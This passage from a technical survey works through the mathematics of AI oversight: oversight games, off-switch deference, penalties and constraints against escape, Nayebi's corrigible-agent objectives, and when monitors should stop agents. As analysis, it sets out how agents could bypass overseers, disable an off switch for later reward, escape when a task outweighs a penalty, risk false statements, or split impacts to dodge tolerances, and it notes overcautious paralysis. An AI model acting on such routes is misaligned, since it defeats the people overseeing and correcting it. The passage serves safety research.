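Nor does a shared reward ensure that the players find the safe solution. Consider a single step at the edge of the lava, with the costs from the first experiment:

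| | Overseer trusts | Overseer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Asking only adds a penalty if the overseer trusts, and overseeing only adds one if the agent plays. Playing and trusting is therefore also stable, though disastrous for both. The theory ensures that simple learning methods approach some stable pair of policies, but not necessarily the safe one. In the lava experiment, the agent began by asking about half the time and the overseer by overseeing about half the time, which gave them many chances to discover that asking and overseeing work together.

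### Private knowledge on both sides

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) focuses on an agent's reluctance to ask an overseer who will not listen. Tong keeps the choices of the Oversight Game but gives each side private knowledge. The overseer knows which outcomes are valuable, and the agent knows how good its proposed action is. In a contextual bandit, actions do not affect the physical situation in later rounds, though what the players learn still carries over. This simplification allows exact solutions for a single round.

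In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grasp from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator cannot see. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of such a hazard. For this operator, the grasp is worth 430 on average if the rack is sound and −840 if it is damaged, so its expected value is

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

The robot assigns a 50% probability to the operator having these preferences and 50% to the operator accepting the grasp in either case. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and overseeing carries none.

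If the operator treats a question as uninformative, the expected value remains 49 and the operator allows the grasp. The robot predicts this and doesn't ask, because asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing the decision. It then carries out a grasp it knows to be harmful, even though it shares the operator's payoff.

If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only about damaged racks, a question raises the operator's estimate of a hazard from 30% to 100%, and the operator stops the grasp. Asking about a damaged rack gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320, or 96 when averaged over all racks.

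Under this shared understanding, the robot should ask whenever the chance that the operator would want to stop it exceeds 100/840, or about 12%, regardless of the operator's prior estimate of the hazard. Without the shared understanding, that estimate must also exceed 430/1,270, or about 34%. Tong calls the cases that meet the first condition but not the second a "slab" of avoidable harm.

The operator can learn from results over several rounds. In the example, one grasp from a damaged rack is enough, since every possible outcome raises the operator's estimate above 34%, but that grasp costs 840 on average. Less obvious hazards take longer to recognize. For instance, damaged racks might cause visible trouble in 10% of grasps and sound ones in 5%. If the operator starts with an estimate of 10%, reaching the same threshold takes between 74 and 108 grasps on average, by Tong's formula.

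The robot could speed this up by asking even though the operator will ignore the first question. It loses 100 now and the current grasp still goes ahead, but the operator is ready to intervene from the next round. This is better than never asking if the chance that the operator would want to stop the robot exceeds the earlier 12% divided by γ, or about 13% for γ = 0.9. Tong has not determined the best policy over many rounds, which might combine both kinds of learning.

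The example also suggests why a cautious agent should not ask about everything. If the robot asked about sound racks too, the operator could no longer use its questions to tell them from damaged ones, and would be back at 30%. The language models in the previous experiment asked selectively enough to avoid this. If a quarter of their steps had been risky, about 89% of their questions would have concerned risky steps.

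### How closely the payoffs must match

Tong, Garber and colleagues, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues all assume that the players have identical payoffs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same assumption when it models the shutdown problem as a game in which the human sends a shutdown command along with preferences over the agent's actions. The potential condition in the Oversight Game looks weaker because it allows the players' rewards to differ.

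The guarantee requires a function Φ that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its choice. In a one-step version, the agent starts with play and the overseer with trust. The agent switches to ask, the overseer switches to oversee, the agent returns to play, and the overseer returns to trust. Φ ends where it began, so the gains each player makes from its own switches must add up to zero. Any penalty a player incurs for its own choice cancels out, which leaves the requirement that a correction change both players' payoffs by the same amount. If a correction raises the overseer's payoff by 10 and lowers the agent's by 10, no such Φ exists and the guarantee does not apply.

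Overman and Bayati describe a second design, in which the only correction is a shutdown worth zero to both players. The proposed action may be worth more to the overseer than to the agent. By the same calculation, a one-step version of this game has a potential only if the action is worth exactly the same to both. The overseer may still bear a private penalty for each question, but this departs only slightly from a shared payoff.

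They do prove an approximate version. If the players' rewards differ from a common reward by at most κ per step, a switch to autonomy that benefits the agent lowers the overseer's total discounted reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and a common reward of 1 per step, that total is 100 for a run. A κ of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 4, and a κ of 0.25 allows a loss of up to 100, so the bound then offers little protection.

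An agent may still defer when its payoffs differ from the overseer's. In the earlier off-switch game with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, suppose the agent values acting at k more than the overseer does. Deferring to a perfect overseer avoids an average harm of 0.40, but the overseer stops the agent 31% of the time, and the agent loses k with each stop. The agent therefore defers as long as k is below 0.40/0.31, or about 1.28, which is the average harm of the actions the overseer would stop. By a similar calculation, Tong's robot would keep asking unless it valued completing the grasp at over 640 more than the operator did.

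These margins are generous for a single action, but a permanent shutdown ends the whole run. An agent with γ = 0.99 that values each step of running 0.02 more than its overseer does has a total bias of 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2. If U in the normal example is the value of the rest of the run to the overseer, this bias exceeds 1.28, so the agent would bypass even an overseer who never makes a mistake.

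## Constraints, penalties and strict priorities

An agent may stop deferring to its overseer if it values continuing to run slightly more than the overseer values it. Some designers therefore write "do not undermine oversight" directly into the agent's objective instead of relying on its reasons to defer. They can do this with a penalty, a limit on violations, or a rule that puts oversight ahead of the task regardless of the task's value.

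### Penalties

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the simple worker would give up at most 48.75r to escape. A penalty of 50 for escaping therefore deters it when r = 1. If it moves to a job with r = 2, the threshold rises to 97.5 and the same penalty no longer deters it. The threshold also rises if the worker is more patient, reaching about 908 with r = 1 and γ = 0.999.

A designer who knows the highest possible reward per step, r_max, can choose a penalty that always deters escape in this model, because the agent never gains more than γr_max/(1 − γ) by escaping, which is 99r_max for γ = 0.99. Without a cap on reward, some task will always be worth more than the penalty. Nayebi raises this objection and adds that an agent can look for loopholes in a penalty that its designers have not fully specified.

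A very large penalty leads to the excessive caution that Holtman warned about. If an agent estimates that an ordinary action has a 0.1% chance of counting as an escape, a penalty of 10,000 makes it reject the action whenever the gain is below 10.

### Limits on expected violations

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the task and the safety rule separate. Each action has a cost C(s, a) as well as a reward, and the agent solves

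max over π of E[Σ γᵗ R_t], subject to E[Σ γᵗ C_t] ≤ d.

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a standard way to train such an agent. The agent receives R − λC, where the multiplier λ sets the penalty for a violation. Training raises λ while the agent exceeds the limit. λ can be zero if the agent would stay below the limit without a penalty.

Suppose an escape has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the limit on expected cost is d = 0.1. The worker decides once, at the start of its run, whether to escape. It escapes if the Lagrange multiplier is below 48.75r and complies if it is above. At exactly 48.75r it is indifferent, and the best policy within the limit is to escape with a probability of 10%. Complying is worth 50.25r and escaping is worth 99r, so this policy is worth 0.9 × 50.25r + 0.1 × 99r = 55.1r. The multiplier therefore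 equals the threshold cost and doubles when r doubles, while a fixed penalty does not adjust. But if the designer freezes the multiplier after training at r = 1, it becomes a fixed penalty, and the worker escapes when r later rises to 2.

Optimal policies in these problems often randomise. For a sensor with a limited energy budget, *Age Minimization with Energy and Distortion Constraints* (2023) proves that some optimal policy is a mixture of two deterministic policies that differ in at most one state. Mixing lets the policy use its whole budget, which is harmless for a sensor that is supposed to use its energy, but under a limit on escapes it means the best permitted agent uses up its allowance of escapes.

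Discounting weakens the limit further, because later violations count for less. A worker that can postpone its escape can comply for 115 steps and then, if it is still running, escape with certainty. The expected discounted cost is just under 0.1, yet the worker escapes in 31% of runs. In the other 69%, the overseer happens to shut it down first.

### Limits on probability and limits at every step

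Even without discounting, an expected cost does not show how violations are spread across runs. One policy might commit ten violations per run in 1% of runs, while another commits one violation per run in 10% of runs. Both average 0.1 violations per run. A rule that allows violations in at most 5% of runs permits the first policy and forbids the second, even though the first policy's bad runs are much worse. A rule that allows no violations at any step forbids both policies.

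A limit on the probability of a violation also has to state the period it covers. If the steps are independent, a 0.1% chance of a violation at each step means a 63% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps.

*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes hard limits for some objectives of advanced AI systems, such as privacy and consent. The system first discards every action that breaks a constraint applying in the current context, then chooses among the rest. No benefit can justify a violation, so a prohibited irreversible action stays ruled out even if it would probably complete the user's task. However, a filter that checks only the present action can let an agent reach a situation where every available action breaks a constraint, so the filter must also check where each action leads.

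### The case for strict priority

Under a strict priority, the agent compares its options on safety first and uses task performance only to break ties. Decision theorists call such preferences lexicographic, because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. The preferences are also non-Archimedean, meaning that no gain in task performance can make up for even a small loss of safety.

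*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, from December 2025, argues that an agent needs such preferences to be both useful and safe to shut down. In its model, a person tells the agent either to shut down or to keep running. The agent has four options:

- **Do nothing**, which leaves the person's instruction in force.
- **Block** the shutdown and carry out some task.
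- **Cause** a shutdown.
- **Defer**, which lets the person choose among the other three.

The agent should never block a shutdown the person wants or cause one the person does not want. Its preferences about shutdown should also be independent of its preferences about the task, which makes its utility a sum of two terms, one for being on or off and one for the task. The paper proves that this sum can meet both requirements for every task only if the on/off term depends on the person's instruction. One solution gives the agent a bonus G for being in whichever state the person asked for.

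The bonus G must be larger than any difference the agent's tasks can make. If each task can make a difference of up to 10, a bonus of 50 is enough for four tasks but not for six. An agent with arbitrarily many tasks would need an infinite bonus, but adding infinity to any task value gives infinity, so the agent could no longer tell good work from bad. The paper therefore keeps the bonus term and the task value as separate numbers, and the agent compares task values only when the bonus terms are equal.

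This result shows that no single finite bonus works for every number of tasks, but not that every safe agent needs lexicographic preferences. If γ = 0.99 and the tasks can change the reward by at most 10 per step, they can change the total discounted reward by at most 1,000, so a bonus above 1,000 would be enough.

The paper's warning about training data applies whether a designer uses a constraint, a penalty or a strict priority. Suppose an agent learns about shutdown from people's choices, but the data omit the instruction to shut down and mostly contain cases in which people wanted a shutdown. The agent learns that people like shutdowns, so it causes them. The paper therefore recommends specifying the shutdown term by hand and learning only the task from data.

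### Why people's preferences may be incomplete

The same paper argues that agents must allow for incomplete preferences in the people they learn from, whereas POST concerns gaps in the agent's own preferences.

Suppose one answer to a customer is more helpful and another protects privacy better, and the person comparing them has no fixed rate for trading helpfulness against privacy. If training forces a choice, they may choose differently on different days. An agent that assumes a single utility function will treat this inconsistency as error. If the agent is also certain of its own estimate of that function, it never defers, because it expects the person's mistakes only to make the result worse.

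Letting people answer "I can't compare these" removes the apparent errors. The paper proves that deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, meaning that no other option is better by the paper's standard for comparing several utilities at once. But the agent may still have no basis for choosing between deferring and acting. The extension to shutdown also assumes that people make mistakes only about the task, never about whether they want the agent to stop.

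### Nayebi's five objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the most detailed construction of this kind. The setting is a one-round version of Garber and colleagues' off-switch game, in which the agent can also send a message. Its utility is a weighted sum of five objectives, shown here with weights that meet the theorem's conditions when the task is worth between −10 and 10:

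| Objective | Score for the round | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| U₁: deference | +1 for waiting for approval; −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | α₁ = 73 |
| U₂: switch access | Minus the change in the probability that the off switch works | α₂ = 43 |
| U₃: truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent says is true; −1 otherwise | α₃ = 42 |
| U₄: low impact | Minus the average change in how well the world serves a range of other goals, from 0 to −1 | α₄ = 41 |
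| U₅: task | Ordinary usefulness, from −B to B | α₅ = 1 |

The weights must decrease from α₁ to α₅ and leave these gaps:

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

Here c is the size of the smallest nonzero impact the agent can have, which is 0.5 in the example. Even the worst result of waiting, 73 − 42 − 41 − 10 = −20, is better than the best result of acting without approval, −73 + 42 + 10 = −21.

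Nayebi proves that every optimal agent in this game waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and minimizes its impact, and only then pursues the task. The result does not depend on what the overseer knows or how often they make mistakes. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, this agent would always ask, which lowers the average payoff from 1.75 to 1 unless the agent can report which code it has.

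Obedience does not guarantee a good outcome. If an action is worth −2 and shutdown is worth −1, an obedient agent whose overseer approves everything will take the action. To guarantee people an outcome worth at least zero, Nayebi adds Carey and Everitt's requirements of vigilance and caution.

### Finite weights still set a price

The weighted sum is still a single number, although Nayebi describes it as lexicographic. The safety weights act as penalties large enough to outweigh a capped task. If the task could be worth 11 instead of 10, the worst case for waiting would be −21 and the best case for acting −20, so the proof would fail.

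The weights also allow the agent to risk a false statement for a higher task score. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that a statement is true. If the statement is false, the truthfulness score falls from +1 to −1, which lowers the weighted total by 84, so the expected loss from making the statement is 0.84. The agent will make it if this wins an approval that adds 1 to the task score. Yet according to the theorem, an optimal agent never says anything false. The proof replaces each false statement with a true one, which an agent can do only if it knows which of its statements are false.

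A strictly lexicographic agent would not accept this risk, however large the benefit. It would also stay silent about anything it was not completely certain of.

### Learned objectives and many rounds

Developers would have to learn these objectives from data, and the agent would plan imperfectly. For one round, Nayebi proves that

Pr(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)(ε_plan + 4ε_model).

The agent fails if it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact. The Δs measure how far the weights exceed the required gaps. The error ε_plan is the value lost through poor planning, and ε_model is the largest error in the learned total. In the example, the Δs are 1, 23 and 0.5. With perfect planning and an ε_model of 0.01, the bound is 12%, although the total can reach 125. Larger weights increase the Δs but also magnify any error in the objectives they multiply.

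The abstract gives the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem limits the largest error in any possible situation. That standard is much harder to meet, because a model that is accurate on average can be badly wrong in a rare case such as an emergency stop.

Over many rounds, the agent maximises the discounted sum of the same five objectives. It can also create subagents, which inherit these objectives, and this addresses the fourth of the 2015 conditions. But the deference reward now gives the agent a reason to keep running. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, waiting earns 73 per round, which is worth about 3,670 in total under oversight and 7,300 without any risk of shutdown. By disabling the switch in the first round, the agent loses 146 in deference, 43 in switch access and up to 41 in impact. If it earns no deference reward once it is off, it therefore gains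 by disabling the switch and then waiting for approval in every later round.

The theorem excludes such cases by requiring each Δ to be larger than anything the agent could gain in later rounds. Nayebi's appendix shows that suitable weights can achieve this only if γ is below a limit that is at most 1/3. For more patient agents, the appendix proposes clipping the rewards. Clipping every round's rewards to the same range would not be enough, because it shrinks the margins along with the later rewards.

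The guarantees for many rounds are also weak in other respects:

- **Failure.** The bound grows roughly as γ^(−T) over T rounds. With γ = 0.3, ten rounds multiply the one-round error term by about 73,000.
- **Loss of control.** Nayebi represents lost control by a meter that runs from 0 to 1. Even if no failure occurs, the theorem only shows that the chance of the meter exceeding 0.9 within 100 rounds is at most 99.6%.
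- **Benefit to people.** The theorem requires the task to be worth at least B in the worst safe situation. As B is also the most it can be worth, the formula leaves no room for any error.

In an online discussion, Nayebi replied to a related concern by saying that the four safety objectives are tests of the current step and only the task requires long-term planning. An agent built that way would not disable its switch to collect future deference rewards. However, the multi-round theorem uses a discounted sum of all five objectives, so it does not describe such an agent. A filter on each action, followed by long-term planning for the task, would be closer to what Nayebi described.

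### Agents that other people can modify

Correct objectives offer no protection once an attacker has overwritten them. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent modified in this way and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility.

The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For any program, one can build an agent that runs it and misbehaves if and only if the program stops. A perfect safety checker could determine whether the agent ever misbehaves, and so whether the program ever stops, which is impossible.

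The theorem rules out a checker that works for every agent, but people may still be able to verify a particular agent, especially one designed to be easy to verify. Nayebi also shows that checking is feasible over a limited number of steps, by simulating the agent repeatedly and counting violations. The definition of safety requires a zero chance of violation within those steps, but the test in the proof accepts any agent whose estimated violation rate is below 25%. An agent that misbehaves in 10% of runs could therefore pass. A stricter test could lower the 25% threshold, but no finite number of clean runs can show that the chance of a violation is exactly zero.

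### Paralysis under uncertainty

An agent with strict priorities may never do its task. The task affects its choice only between plans that tie on every higher priority, and exact ties are rare when outcomes are uncertain. A strict agent prefers a plan that achieves nothing to one that does excellent work if the first lowers the chance of a violation by even one in a billion. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so an agent that puts "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to fetch coffee by car.

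*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* raises the driving example and replies that a shutdown command is much clearer than a rule against killing. Surrounding systems can also make the consequences of shutdown manageable, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. This is a good answer for an agent that has just received a command, but it is less convincing for an agent deciding what to do beforehand, because almost any action could slightly change the chance that a later command gets through. The paper's model avoids this difficulty by letting the agent choose directly whether it is on or off.

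In the version published in February 2026, Nayebi suggests another answer, which is to count only impacts above some tolerance. This would let the agent get on with its work, but it could also divide a large change into steps that each stay within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, it could spread an impact of 0.5 evenly over 50 steps without any penalty.

### What the cap costs

Nayebi's proof requires a cap on the task reward, and Nayebi notes that designers can clip or rescale any bounded reward to fit. Suppose projects are worth up to 1,000 and the cap is 10. If the designer clips the rewards, the agent treats a project worth 10 and one worth 1,000 as equal. If the designer divides all rewards by 100, the agent still ranks projects correctly, but a difference of 1 shrinks to 0.01, which small errors in the learned objectives can hide. Requiring approval for every action also takes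 up the overseer's time, which the utility function does not include.

*Corrigibility Transformation* claims to avoid any loss of performance, and says that earlier work had not specified goals that were both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. Its small bonus for accepting updates works without a cap on the task reward, but the agent must have a way to refuse updates without penalty, which Nayebi's construction does not require.

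Wilbin reports that the researcher Max Harms proposes training AI systems to have corrigibility as their only objective, instead of using it to constrain other goals. A safety objective would then have no separate task reward to outweigh, but all of the system's behaviour would depend on how well its developers had defined and trained corrigibility.

### Specifying what to protect

A penalty, a limit and a strict priority all need a correct description of what counts as undermining oversight. Nayebi's switch-access objective penalises any change in the probability that the switch works, including an improvement. If a fault has cut that probability to 50%, fully repairing the switch scores −0.5 and leaving it broken scores 0. The objective therefore discourages repairs that were required under the 2015 description of corrigibility.

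Nayebi revised some of these definitions for the published version. The original low-impact objective compared the world before and after the agent's move, so the agent could be penalized for changes it had not caused. The revised objective compares the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in that step. Nayebi also uses this objective to block statements that are true but misleading, and adds a measure of whether the agent's own values have changed.

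The low-impact objective covers only what its designers include. In the online discussion, a reader asked whether the protected core should include not killing everybody, since nobody could correct the agent if everyone were dead. Nayebi answered that designers could add this as another measure of impact. The reader thought it should have higher priority, alongside deference and the off switch.

People can also make errors when they turn a priority into a formula. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to produce scientific ideas, using a reward that the paper calls lexicographic. A checklist has five primary requirements, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. If an idea meets at least four primary requirements, the reward counts only the primary ones. Otherwise it counts all nine. With one point per requirement, the printed formula gives 5 points to an idea that meets every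 requirement, but 7 to one that fails two primary requirements and meets all the others.

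## When an overseer should check and when it should stop the agent

Designers may get one of an agent's objectives wrong even if they rank them carefully, so someone has to watch the agent and decide when to step in. Most models of this decision share the main assumption of Yan and colleagues' model, that the agent's policy is fixed. The assumption is reasonable for a coding agent that gets stuck or misreads its task, but not for an agent that adapts to its overseer, like the one Overman and Bayati trained.

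### The threshold for stopping

Let q be the overseer's belief that the agent is faulty. If the agent runs, a sound one brings a benefit b and a faulty one causes a loss L. Stopping it is worth 0. Letting it run is therefore worth

(1 − q)b − qL,

which is negative when q exceeds b/(b + L). With b = 1 and L = 19, the threshold is 5%, so the overseer should stop an agent that is 94% likely to be sound.

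If stopping the agent costs c, the threshold rises to (b + c)/(b + L). Tong derives the same expression for the warehouse robot's operator. If overseeing cost the operator 100, the threshold would rise from 34% to 42%.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the overseer starts with a belief of 1% and uses the monitor from the first section, which flags 80% of faulty agents and 5% of sound ones. Without a check, the overseer lets the agent run, which is worth 0.99 − 0.19 = 0.80. With a check, the belief rises to 13.9% after a flag, and the overseer stops the agent. Without a flag it falls to 0.2%, and the agent runs. The check prevents a loss of 19 in 0.8% of cases and forgoes a benefit of 1 in 4.95% of cases, so it is worth

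0.008 × 19 − 0.0495 × 1 = 0.10.

A check has value only if its result could change the decision:

| Belief before the check | After a flag | Without a flag | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.1% | 0.04% | 0 |
| 1% | 13.9% | 0.2% | 0.10 |
| 5% | 46% | 1.1% | 0.71 |
| 15% | 74% | 3.6% | 0.24 |
| 25% | 84% | 6.6% | 0 |

At 0.2%, the overseer would let the agent run even after a flag, and at 25% it would stop the agent even without one. The check is worth most at the threshold, where the overseer is indifferent between letting the agent run and stopping it.

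A flag from a second, independent monitor would raise the probability from 13.9% to 72%. But real monitors often make the same errors, for example because they all read the same log. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) shows that if the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of r, the variance of the monitors' average reading never falls below r times that of a single monitor, however many the overseer adds.

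### Looking more than once

If each check costs 0.10, there are two thresholds instead of one. Below a belief of about 1%, the overseer lets the agent run because a check costs more than it is worth. Above about 18%, the overseer stops the agent without checking. In between, it checks. Allowing further checks can only widen this middle range.

The threshold also moves if the overseer learns by watching the agent work. Suppose a sound agent earns 1 at every step, a faulty one loses 19 at every step, and the monitor reports after each step. The overseer can stop the agent for good at any time. This is an optimal stopping problem, and its Bellman equation is

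V(q) = max{ 0, (1 − q)b − qL + γ E[V(q′)] },

where q′ is the belief after the next report. The beliefs at which the second term is larger form the continuation region, and the rest form the stopping region.

At q = 5% the next step has an expected value of zero, but continuing is still better than stopping because the step produces a report, and the overseer can then stop the agent if it is flagged. If only two steps are possible and γ = 1, the first is worth 1 − 20q and the second, taken only if there is no flag, is worth 0.95 − 4.75q. Their sum is positive when q is below 7.9%.

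With no final step and γ = 0.9, the threshold is much higher. An overseer who stops at the first flag gains by starting the agent whenever q is below 23%. The best rule is more lenient about a single flag after a long clean record, so its threshold is at least 23%. It can't exceed 34%, the threshold for an overseer who learns the truth after one step.

An overseer who can check again should therefore let an agent continue despite far more suspicion than the one-step rule suggests, but only because a faulty agent does limited damage before the next check. If the agent's first step could cause the whole loss, later reports would come too late. The calculation also assumes that the agent's condition never changes and that the monitor's errors are independent across steps. The next section describes a different model for incidents that come in clusters.

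An agent can also turn faulty partway through a run, for instance after reading a malicious instruction on a web page. The overseer then has to notice the change before it does damage. Nagaraj and Lee give the average delay before an alarm as

Δ × (1/2 + log(1/α)/D),

where Δ is the time between looks, α sets the tolerance for false alarms, and D measures how much one look reveals about the change. In their example, a trading agent starts to drift towards a limit on its borrowing and would reach it in 20 seconds. With ten looks per second, D = 0.2 and α = 0.001, the average delay is 3.5 seconds, which leaves plenty of time. With one look every 30 seconds, the agent passes the limit before the overseer looks again. By the same formula, and allowing 0.05 seconds to react, the average delay stays below 20 seconds only if the overseer looks at least every 0.57 seconds.

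### Review, rollback and throttling

Shutting the agent down is often more drastic than necessary. Nagaraj and Lee's overseer can also hold an action for human review, roll back the agent's changes, or throttle the agent, for instance by limiting how fast it acts. The run then continues from a better position, and the overseer may have to intervene again later. Impulse control is the mathematics of such discrete, costly interventions.

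Let z describe the overseer's beliefs about the agent's condition, and let v(z) be the lowest expected cost of all future harm and interventions, with later costs discounted. It satisfies a quasi-variational inequality:

min{ 𝓛v − ρv + h, 𝓜v − v } = 0, where 𝓜v(z) = min over ξ of { v(z + ξ) + c(ξ) }.

Here h is the rate of harm, ρ is the discount rate, and 𝓛v is the expected rate at which v changes while the overseer waits. An intervention moves the situation from z to z + ξ and costs c(ξ), so 𝓜v is the cost of making the best intervention now and acting optimally afterwards.

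Neither expression inside the braces can be negative, because the best plan never costs more than waiting a moment or intervening at once. At least one is always zero. The overseer should wait where the first is zero and intervene where the second is zero. Stopping was always worth 0 in the stopping problem, but here the cost of intervening includes v itself, because the overseer has to deal with whatever happens after the reset.

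For example, suppose waiting now leads to expected costs of 12. A rollback costs 5 and leaves expected future costs of 4, while throttling costs 1 and leaves 7. The overseer should throttle the agent, because the total is 8, compared with 9 for a rollback and 12 for waiting.

When there is no uncertainty, an overseer should intervene less often if each intervention costs more. Suppose an agent's accumulated mistakes cause harm at a rate that starts at zero and grows by 1 per hour, and a rollback resets the rate to zero at a cost of c. Rolling back every T hours costs c/T + T/2 per hour on average, which is lowest at T = √(2c). Quadrupling c from 2 to 8 therefore only doubles the best interval, from two hours to four.

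The classical solution is a fixed "wait-then-intervene" rule, where the situation alone determines when and how strongly the overseer acts. *A Two-fold Randomization Framework for Impulse Control Problems* (2025) points out that such a rule is restrictive when the overseer has to learn the harms and costs from data. It randomises both the timing and the size of interventions so that the overseer gathers information about alternatives. An overseer of a real agent would have to weigh that information against the harm a badly timed intervention could do.

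### Actions that nobody can undo

None of these tools helps once an agent has sent a payment or deleted the only copy of a database. Nagaraj and Lee represent such an action as an event that takes no time and occurs at a rate Λ. The probability that it happens within a time T is

1 − e^(−ΛT),

and they prove that this is the same for every monitoring and intervention rule, with one monitor or a hundred. The only way to lower it is to lower Λ beforehand by taking the action out of the agent's reach.

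Most of this result follows directly from Nagaraj and Lee's assumption, which they defend at some length, that no intervention during the run changes Λ. But an overseer who shuts down a suspicious agent prevents any deletions it would have made later. The theorem therefore applies to irreversible actions that come without warning, from agents that keep running. When faulty agents usually show signs of trouble first, monitoring can prevent some of the damage, as it did in the one-step example.

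The advice is still sound because an overseer can't count on a warning. Nagaraj and Lee observe that trading firms enforce hard limits before an order goes out instead of relying on monitoring to catch an oversized trade afterwards. Similarly, a company can withhold production passwords from a coding agent or block a customer-service agent from issuing payments.

Designers can also make an irreversible action take time to complete. The trading agent's overseer needs about 3.5 seconds on average to notice a change, so if a payment took a minute to settle, the overseer would usually have time to cancel it. Nagaraj and Lee count a settlement delay or a required confirmation step as prevention, because the designer has to build it in before the run.

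### Predicting failure does not show what to do about it

The overseer of a software agent is often another program that estimates how likely a run is to fail and intervenes when the risk is high. Researchers usually judge these programs' predictions by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

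Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a predictor of agent failure with an AUROC of 0.94 and found that acting on its warnings often made agents perform worse. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its instructions. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, even with the variant that worked best for each agent, success rates fell from 64% to 38.5% for one agent and from 57% to 55% for another, and stayed at 70% for a third.

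An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed or disrupt one that would have succeeded. If p is the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failing runs that it rescues and d the share of successful runs that it ruins, the success rate changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d.

Intervention therefore helps only if the failure rate p exceeds d/(r + d), where d is the disruption rate and r is the recovery rate. The agent that lost 25 points failed on 36% of tasks. Because its disruption rate was 7.3 times its recovery rate, it would have had to fail on more than 88% of them for intervention to help.

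Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates in a pilot of 50 tasks. In a simulated household where one agent failed 89% of the time, the pilot gave r = 12% and d = 56%, which put the threshold at 82%. The formula predicted a small gain, and in the full test of 202 tasks the success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6%. However, at an 89% failure rate, 50 tasks include only five or six successes per pass, so the estimate of d is rough. A pilot this small is better suited to ruling out a harmful intervention than to predicting the size of a gain.

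An overseer needs to know how each intervention would change a run's outcome. A better predictor of failure would not provide this, because the probability of failure describes only what happens if the overseer does nothing. Suppose two runs both have an 82% chance of failing, and success is worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0. Letting either run continue has an expected value of −0.64. The overseer could instead hand the run to a stronger model, which reduces the payoff by 0.05. If the stronger model has a 90% chance of finishing the first run successfully and a 5% chance for the second, handing over is worth 0.75 for the first and −0.95 for the second. The overseer should therefore hand over the first run and quit the second, but no threshold on the risk score can separate them because both runs have the same score.

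*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers replayed agents' runs in the simulated household up to a chosen point, then tried every option from there: continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Among runs with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. One standard method of correcting the probabilities cut a confidence score's average error from 0.463 to 0.006, but it did not improve decisions based on the score because it left the runs in the same order.

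They then trained two predictors on the same information with the same method, one to predict failure and the other to predict the value of handing over. The average loss compared with the best available option was 0.51 for the first and 0.09 for the second. In a live test on 300 new tasks, a controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35% of runs and had a success rate of 45%. The controller that relied on predicted failure handed over 48% and had a success rate of 37%. Handing over every run gave a success rate of 40%.

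These differences are large, but the improved controller scored only 0.03 higher than a policy of quitting every task at the first opportunity, because a failure subtracted as much from the score as a success added. The gains were much smaller in other settings, and on one set of reasoning questions they were indistinguishable from zero. The intervention there was to have the model check its own answer, which may not have helped enough for its timing to matter. Trying every option requires an environment that developers can replay, and it took about twice as much computation as letting the runs continue.

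A coding agent's run can fail because the task is hard, the model is weak, or this attempt happened to go wrong, and a retry is likely to help only in the last case. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) studied 3,492 runs by seven models on 500 software problems. Failure predictors that read the run reached an AUROC of about 0.62, while a score based only on the share of other models that failed the problem reached 0.92. After accounting for problem difficulty and model ability, Shi and Assunção found that reading the run added nothing measurable.

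An alarm of this kind mostly goes off on hard problems, where a retry would probably fail too. But retries could help a lot. In a separate set of repeated runs by two older models, 42% of the variation in results was between attempts by the same model at the same problem.

The overseer's response to an alarm can matter as much as the alarm. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, stopped coding runs that their monitor predicted would fail. Restarting from scratch raised the share of solved problems only from 66.6% to 66.8%. Their restart method, which takes into account that a failing run may contain useful edits, raised it to 71.8%. Wang and Lyu's monitor may also learn more about the run itself than the monitors Shi and Assunção tested, because its training compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, according to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from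 Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026).

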